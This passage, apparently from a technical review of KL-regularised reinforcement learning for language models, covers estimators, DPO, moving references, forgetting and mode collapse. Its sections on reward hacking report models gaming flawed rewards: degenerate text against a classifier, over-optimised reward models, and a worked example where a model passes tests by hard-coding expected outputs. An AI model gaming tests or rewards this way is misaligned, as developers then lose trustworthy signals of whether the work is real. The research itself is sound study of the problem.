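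Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account did not explain why, in an earlier study, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the starting model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum gains exactly σ × √(2 × KL) for every β. The rewards in the running example are far from normal, yet the gain in J divided by √KL stays between 0.64 and 0.69 in all four rows. These results apply to the optima for different values of β, not to the policies that one training run passes through.

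### Two ways to fit the same target

The rewritten objective shows that policy gradients with the penalty minimise KL(π ‖ π*), usually called the reverse KL. EM's M-step minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), if the E-step has reweighted the reference model. If each E-step reweights the latest policy instead, the reweighting accumulates. Two exact rounds at a temperature of 0.5 give the same result as one at 0.25, and further rounds approach the last row of the table.

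If the model can represent π*, both directions of the KL divergence have their minimum there. If it cannot, their minima differ. In a separate example, answers have two tokens, each x or y, and only xx and yy are correct. The reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of 1/4. With β = 0.25, π* gives each correct answer 0.491 and each wrong one 0.009. Suppose the model cannot make its second token depend on its first.

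| Fit | xx | yy | xy or yx | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 | 0.96 |

The forward KL mainly penalises the model for missing answers that the target gives, so the model covers both correct answers but also writes many wrong ones. The reverse KL mainly penalises answers that the target rarely gives, so the model settles on one correct answer (either would do equally well) and almost never gives the other. Real language models can make one token depend on another, so their compromises should be less extreme. A model that could match π* would keep both correct answers under the reverse KL, so the reverse KL does not by itself cause a loss of variety.

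### Direct preference optimisation

The same optimum leads to a method that needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over all possible answers, so no one can compute it for a language model. But under the standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and β log Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises

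−log σ( β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ),

where σ is the logistic function. This is a supervised loss on pairs of answers.

In the running example with β = 0.5, the log ratios at the optimum are 0.93 for B and −1.07 for A. Their difference multiplied by β is 1, which equals the difference between the rewards. DPO therefore reaches these ratios if people prefer B to A with probability σ(1), or 73%. If everyone prefers B, the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. DPO and penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimum only if the preference model is right, the comparisons cover enough answers and the model is flexible enough.

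### Three estimates of the penalty

Reinforcement learning has to estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers. Let w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a whole answer. The three common estimates, K1, K2 and K3, are

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½ × (log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w.

With on-policy samples, K1 averages to KL(π ‖ π_ref) by definition. K3 has the same average because w averages to 1, and K3 is never negative. K2's average only approximates this KL.

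Suppose training has moved the probabilities in the running example to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). K1 is then −0.56 for A and 0.69 for B and C, while K3 is 0.190 for A and 0.193 for B and C. Both average 0.192, but K3 has almost no noise, which makes it appealing. GRPO uses K3.

A good estimate of a penalty's value can still give the wrong gradient. The average of an estimate k is Σ π(y) × k(y), and its gradient has two parts:

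Σ k(y) × ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇k(y).

If the code adds k to the loss and differentiates it, it obtains only the second part, because backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this means for each estimate. Since ∇ log w = −∇ log π and ∇w = −w × ∇ log π, the expected gradients are as follows:

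- K1 gives the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. The term adds noise and no penalty.
- K2 gives the average of −log w × ∇ log π, which is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended.
- K3 gives the average of (1 − w) × ∇ log π. The 1 contributes nothing, which leaves −Σ π_ref(y) × ∇ log π(y), the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π).

K3 in the loss therefore penalises the forward KL, not the reverse KL. Either penalty alone would return the model to π_ref, but they lead to different optima when each is combined with a reward. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the forward KL as β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows how much probability each optimum leaves on A, the wrong answer.

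| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.289 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.161 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000005 | 0.034 |

With a small β, the forward penalty leaves A a probability roughly proportional to β, while the reverse penalty reduces it exponentially.

### Putting the penalty in the reward

The older practice, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as standard, is to subtract β × K1 from the reward. The code treats K1 as a fixed number, and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇ log π. The average of this product is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so K1 gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward, even though it is useless as a loss term.

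K3 does not work when placed in the reward, because its extra w contributes the forward KL's gradient with the wrong sign. The next table shows how strongly each choice pushes A's logit back up towards the reference model at two policies that training might reach. The numbers omit the common factor β.

| Use of the estimate | Gradient of | Push at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Push at (0.01, 0.66, 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
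| K1 in loss | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in loss | reverse KL | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| K3 in loss | forward KL | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| K1 in reward | reverse KL | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| K3 in reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.00 | −0.64 |

Near the reference model, K3 in the loss is almost the same as the intended penalty, but far from it, K3 is about 13 times as strong. This fits Tang and Munos's remark that a correct gradient matters most when the KL divergence is large. K3 in the reward has almost no effect at first and then pushes the model further from the reference.

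These results treat the answer as a single choice. GRPO computes K3 for each token and differentiates each term separately, which ignores how an early token affects the penalty on later ones. Suppose the trained and starting models are equally likely to write a certain first token, but the text that usually follows it adds 2 nats of divergence. The whole-answer penalty discourages the first token, while the token-level version changes only the text after it. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level losses give at best part of the gradient of the whole-answer KL.

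### Does the choice matter in training?

Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3, placing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with RLOO, using on-policy samples, five answers per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1. The results largely match the algebra. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were stable.

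Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward scored higher. With β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 15.9% and 3.7% for the Llama model. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its correct gradient. But lower values of β also gave better results, and the forward penalty can be much stronger at the same β, so this may explain part of K3's disadvantage. Tuning β separately for each option would test this.

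The ranking was the same when the answers came from older versions of the model. On Countdown, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained stably with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstably with no penalty or with the other two options. No option gives an exact gradient in this setting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all the sampled estimates become biased on old answers unless the code reweights them, although K2's bias is generally smaller.

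*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a different result for K3. It tested the estimates as losses on diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, and only K2 was stable. With K1, the estimated KL fell far below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably. K3 was probably unstable because the method computes w for the whole answer, exponentiating any error in its log-probability. Shah and colleagues computed w for each token, which keeps it much closer to 1.

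### DeepSeek's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the token's importance ratio, π/π_old. The change corrects for old samples and also fixes the direction of the KL, because the code differentiates the ratio as well. For one token, the gradient is

ratio × [K3 × ∇ log π + ∇K3] = ratio × [(w − 1 − log w) + (1 − w)] × ∇ log π = ratio × (−log w) × ∇ log π.

The two terms in w cancel, leaving the gradient of the reverse KL. The correction matters most for tokens that the current policy rarely writes but the reference model often does. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.7, w is 70. Plain K3 then pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of 69, while the corrected version uses a weight of 4.2. According to the report, the large weights made updates noisy and eventually destabilised training.

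The correction still works token by token, so it does not account for effects on later tokens. DeepSeek introduced it together with other stabilising changes and did not report testing it separately. DeepSeek also reported that the best penalty strength varied between domains, and that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

### References that move

The reference model can be replaced with the current policy from time to time during training. If training reached the optimum before each reset, the rewards would accumulate as they do in repeated EM, and k rounds would give the same policy as one round with a penalty coefficient of β/k. Real training stops short of each optimum, so the result may also depend on the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved summarisation, and they attribute this to training reaching flatter regions where the reward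 model is more accurate.

Zhang and Ba move the reference a little at a time. After each update, its weights become η times their old value plus 1 − η times the current policy's weights. Their analysis shows how this differs from a fixed reference. Let α be the learning rate, and let λ measure how quickly the KL divergence grows when the weights move in a given direction. If the reward's gradient stays constant, the policy eventually moves in that direction at

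(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

times its speed without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.09, this is a tenth of the normal speed. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the speed falls to zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. A moving reference therefore acts more like a trust region, slowing the policy most in the directions that change its outputs most. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the policy overshoots the reference by more each time and training becomes unstable.

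Zhang and Ba also reduced the noise in the penalty. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the exact KL at each position from the probabilities of every possible next token under both models, which cannot be noisier than using only the sampled token. But storing all these probabilities takes a lot of memory, because modern vocabularies have roughly 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimate computes the penalty exactly for the k most probable tokens and uses one random draw to represent the rest. A correction term, whose value is always zero, keeps the estimate's gradient unbiased.

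Replacing GRPO's fixed reference with a moving one raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. In a second experiment, Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| Moving reference, K3 | 34.8 |
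| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3 |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL plus a spreading term | 42.5 |

K3 in the loss already follows the forward KL's gradient, so the rise from 34.8% to 42.3% comes mostly from making the same penalty less noisy. The reverse KL needed the spreading term, which moves probability from the top k tokens to the others, to catch up with the forward KL. Zhang and Ba's preference for the forward KL may therefore have more to do with keeping the policy varied than with the direction of the KL. The forward KL scored 42.2% using only the 32 most probable tokens, so an exactly unbiased gradient made little difference here.

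Zhang and Ba recommend a token-level penalty in the loss for long reasoning, whereas Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward, which penalises the whole answer. Zhang and Ba's main evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a whole-answer penalty and a moving reference, scored only 10.6% on the search task. Because they compare against one complete method, differences other than the penalty could explain the low score. Answer length could also explain the disagreement, because a whole-answer penalty adds up noise from every later token, and Shah and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in their on-policy tests. Testing both penalties on the same long tasks, with β tuned separately for each, would help settle the question.

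## Does staying close to the starting model prevent reward hacking, forgetting and loss of variety?

Staying close to the starting model helps with all three problems but solves none of them. A KL penalty keeps answers fluent and can halt training before a flawed reward does much damage, but it penalises a rare good answer as much as an equally rare bad one. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to forget less than fine-tuned ones even without a penalty, apparently because they learn from their own answers. For variety, the penalty can at best preserve the starting model's mix of equally good answers, which may already be narrow.

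### Training without a penalty

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not want. Ziegler and colleagues gave an early example in 2019, when they used a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, GPT-2 learned to continue a passage of fiction with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the two samples printed for that passage were identical. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also led to gibberish.

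The runs with human feedback adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. The raters judged only style, so the KL penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep text coherent without making it good. A coding error once reversed the reward while the penalty kept pulling the model towards natural language. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit.

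The penalty also did not stop the summarisation models from copying. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of the output on one dataset and 98% on the other. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate.

### True reward rises, then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

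The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of KL(current ‖ start), the curve for reinforcement learning was approximately

true reward = d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 as an illustration. The true reward is 1.5 at a divergence of 5 nats, peaks at 1.8 near 20 nats and is back to zero near 148. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

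Gao and colleagues then varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the starting model, much as stopping early would. At the same divergence, penalised runs scored higher on the proxy reward but the same on the true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and one size of proxy. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful for limiting how far the policy moves, but a developer who can measure true quality could get the same benefit by keeping an earlier version of the model.

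The safe distance also depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence at the same reward, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

DPO and similar methods train no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to them, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

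More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data lets a model move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where the two terms are equal, moving further can't raise the ceiling. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats, and doubling them adds only 0.7.

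The experiments on how peak reward depends on M used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments optimised with best-of-n and exponential reweighting of stored answers. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so these limits do not transfer directly to policy-gradient runs.

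### When errors have heavy tails

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask how likely extreme errors are in the starting model's answers. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0. For example, the distribution is heavy-tailed if that chance is 1/t³, but not if it is e^(−t).

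The construction leaves most of the policy almost unchanged but raises the total probability of answers with an error above t to c/t. Those answers add at least c/t × t = c to the average reward. The KL divergence for c = 10 is as follows.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
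| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 points of reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, whatever the value of β. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. The formula for the penalised optimum also fails, because the normalising sum Z is infinite. With the light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

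The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the first row, the starting model writes a suitable answer once in a billion attempts, and on-policy training cannot reinforce an answer it never samples. Kwa and colleagues also think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. Their result requires unbounded rewards, so clipping the reward avoids it, but clipping introduces its own error if extreme outcomes matter.

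The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that would get extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might still find worse errors.

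Light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show that under those conditions a weaker penalty can raise true quality without limit, which conflicts with the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment depended on quality, and they give an example of how this can happen. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to mediocre answers that the model happens to overrate, so selecting harder for the score does not lead to excellent answers.

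### Flawed verifiers

All the results so far concern human preferences or models that approximate them. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 can't produce extreme rewards, but it can accept a wrong answer. In a simple case, Clay and colleagues' model could earn its reward by rambling until the right quotation appeared.

A penalty gives little protection here because it treats all answers with the same reward alike. Suppose the starting model attempts two programming problems, and on each it passes the tests with a trick, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, in 0.1% of attempts. It finds a real solution to the easier problem in 1% of attempts and to the harder one in 0.001%. The formula for the optimum gives these probabilities.

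| Problem | Policy | Real solution | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | start | 1% | 0.1% |
| Easier | β = 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Easier | β = 0.05 | 91% | 9% |
| Harder | start | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Harder | β = 1 | 0.003% | 0.27% |
| Harder | β = 0.05 | 1% | 99% |

A penalty strong enough to keep reward hacking rare also prevents the model from learning the real solution. A weak penalty lets the model learn both, and on the harder problem it mainly learns to hack the reward. Preventing the hacking without also blocking the real solution requires a better verifier.

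He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained models with a related kind of reward. The tasks have answers that a program could check against a key, but no key is supplied, so the reward comes from the model itself. Some methods reward the answer that most samples agree on, and others reward the model's confidence. In their experiments, accuracy rose at first and then fell with every method, and the choice of method affected only when the fall began. These rewards make the model more confident in the answers it already tends to give, which helps if its confident answers are usually right.

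The running example shows why staying close to the starting model does not prevent this. The model gives A, the wrong answer, 70% of the time, so a majority vote rewards A. A policy that always answers A is only 0.36 nats from the start, while the nearest policy that is always correct is 1.20 nats away. A KL limit between those values would therefore allow the policy that is always wrong and exclude every policy that is always correct.

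In He and colleagues' tests, training on small datasets avoided the collapse. The model also kept improving when rewards came from a separate check, in cases where verifying an answer is easier than producing it, though He and colleagues describe that evidence as preliminary. None of this measures how often models trained with good verifiers learn to cheat, or whether a penalty would change the rate.

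### RL's Razor

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and GRPO cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. GRPO used rewards of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at the same accuracy on the new task.

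As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. Of the measurements Shenfeld and colleagues tested, KL(start ‖ new), calculated on prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting under either method.

Most of the evidence for this comes from a small image network. The network was first trained on two tasks, classifying clothes and labelling handwritten digits as odd or even, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. The table gives the share of variation in forgetting that each measurement explained.

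| Measurement | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ new) | 96% |
| KL(new ‖ start) | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Size of weight changes | 34% to 58% |
| Size of changes in internal activations | 52% to 55% |

In the language models, KL(start ‖ new) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also used supervised learning to train the image network on the correct labels that they calculated would change it least. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as the RL-trained model. So forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep that distribution close to the starting model's.

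They attribute the small movement to on-policy samples. On the chemistry task, GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct answers both moved little and forgot little. Two methods that used answers from other sources moved further and forgot more, even though one of them also trained on wrong answers. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is the same as fine-tuning on fresh correct samples, so rejection sampling should also move and forget little if it draws new samples often enough.

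#### A theorem that fits EM better

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy gradients with rewards of 0 or 1 converge to the policy with the smallest KL(new ‖ start) among those that always earn a reward of 1. In the running example, that policy is (0, 2/3, 1/3), with a KL of 1.20 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on B alone ends with a KL of 1.61 nats.

The argument relies on alternating between an exact E-step, which projects onto the correct answers, and an exact M-step, which fits the model to the result. These steps keep B twice as likely as C, but the ordinary policy gradient does not, as the first example of REINFORCE showed. If we follow the exact gradient in tiny steps until A has a probability of 1%, B becomes about 14 times as likely as C. The divergence from the starting model is then 1.34 nats, although 1.14 would have been enough for the same accuracy. Policy gradients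 end up closer to the starting model than fine-tuning on B does, but not as close as the theorem suggests.

### Replications and challenges

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found that GRPO moved the model less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and it also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Its evidence for the KL explanation is weaker. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models moved further but forgot less. Part of the difference from Shenfeld and colleagues' 71% could be noise, since *Retaining by Doing* estimated each divergence from 100 examples, and part could arise because the 71% comes from a curve instead of a straight line.

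*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) more directly challenges the idea that staying close to the starting model prevents forgetting. Its RL-trained model kept more of its old skill than the supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. The study also traced which attention heads, small components of the network, contributed to the old task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of that circuit. KL divergence compares only output probabilities, so it may miss internal changes that matter for old skills.

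*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a model that has to learn a new kind of output while keeping an old one. When the two kinds are well separated, minimising KL(model ‖ target) barely changes the old part of the model's distribution if it is already correct. But this analysis assumes a target that includes the old behaviour in the right proportion, and a reward for the new task alone does not specify such a target.

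*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about penalties. GRPO calculates its penalty only on prompts from the current task, so it protects old skills only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. A guarantee needs the divergence on old prompts. For answers of at most H tokens and rewards in a range of size B, the paper bounds the change in old-task reward by

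B × √(H/2 × average KL per token on the old task).

With B = 1, H = 1,000 and an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 0.22, so even this small divergence can allow a loss of up to 22 percentage points. Calculating the bound also requires prompts from the old tasks, which developers of a general model may not have for every skill they want to keep.

These findings support on-policy training more than the penalty. The models in RL's Razor were trained without a penalty and still forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues mention earlier work on human feedback in which models forgot less with a penalty, but they did not test this. They used language models with 3 billion parameters and left out methods that reuse old samples.

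### Why a penalised optimum can have little variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a penalty for moving away from a starting model with varied answers prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few possibilities. Its proof uses the fact that the penalised optimum multiplies each starting probability by a positive number, so any answer the starting model could write keeps some probability.

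The proof is correct, but "some probability" can be very small. Suppose two answers earn the same reward and the starting model writes one 20% of the time and the other 0.02% of the time. The penalty preserves this 1,000 to 1 ratio for every value of β. Small differences in reward can also create new imbalances. If one answer earns 1 and another 0.9, a β of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

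Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen and colleagues titled *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. The arithmetic above supports that description when β is small or the starting model is already lopsided, but it does not imply that every penalised optimum is narrow. In the running example, the penalty keeps B and C at 2 to 1, whereas the plain gradient had reached 14 to 1.

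*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward itself and describes the penalty as only opposing it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. For B and C, this gives 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.1 = 10. B appears twice as often, but each appearance gets half the weight, so both get the same total push and training moves toward equal shares. If outcomes have different rewards, their shares become proportional to those rewards. The penalty can then serve its original purpose of keeping the model near its starting point. In a language model, a correct answer with a probability of one in a million would get a weight of a million, so a practical version would need some way to limit the noise.

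### Does training reduce what a model can solve?

Variety matters when a model can make several attempts. Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 47.6%, but pass@64 falls from 98% to 53% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 64 attempts.

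With rewards of 0 or 1, the best policy under either the plain or the penalised objective has a success rate on every prompt at least as high as the starting model's, so its pass@k is at least as high too. If pass@k falls, the cause must be the training process. For example, updates for common answers may change the probabilities of rare ones through shared weights, or batches may never contain a rare success.

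The experiments covered here give mixed evidence on whether training narrows what a model can solve. Chaudhry's starting model already scored too close to 100% on pass@64 for the test to show much, but MaxRL's gains on harder mathematics problems suggest that training doesn't always have this effect. Zhang and Ba improved on GRPO in both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k when they replaced the fixed reference model with a moving one. All three experiments used verifier rewards and models of at most 4 billion parameters. MaxRL changes how much each prompt counts, and Zhang and Ba changed the penalty, so more than one part of the algorithm seems to affect variety.

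### Should reasoning training drop the penalty?

One argument for dropping the penalty is that a good verifier is just as accurate far from the starting model as near it, which largely removes one reason for the penalty. With human preferences, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Long reasoning may also require the model to write very differently from how it started, and the penalty adds up over thousands of tokens. Running the reference model on every answer also takes extra computation. The choices of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, described in the previous section, fit these arguments.

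The main argument for keeping the penalty on moving away from the starting model is stability. Shah and colleagues' runs on old samples needed a suitable penalty to stay stable, although a very small one did not stop on-policy GRPO from collapsing on Countdown. Zhang and Ba also argue that a penalty helps a reasoning model retain its base model's abilities. Their method reached 53.9% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO.

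That result only weakly supports staying close to the starting model, because the moving reference limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually drift. If the benefit comes from slower change, a trust region or a correction for mismatched samples might provide it without a fixed reference.

The type of reward is therefore a reasonable first guide to how strongly to hold the model to its starting point. Training against a learned reward model needs some limit, either a penalty or early stopping based on fresh human judgements. With a reliable verifier, a small penalty or none is a sensible starting point if developers check old skills and pass@k during training. Many models learn from both kinds of reward, so a single penalty weight β for all tasks will be too weak for some or too strong for others.
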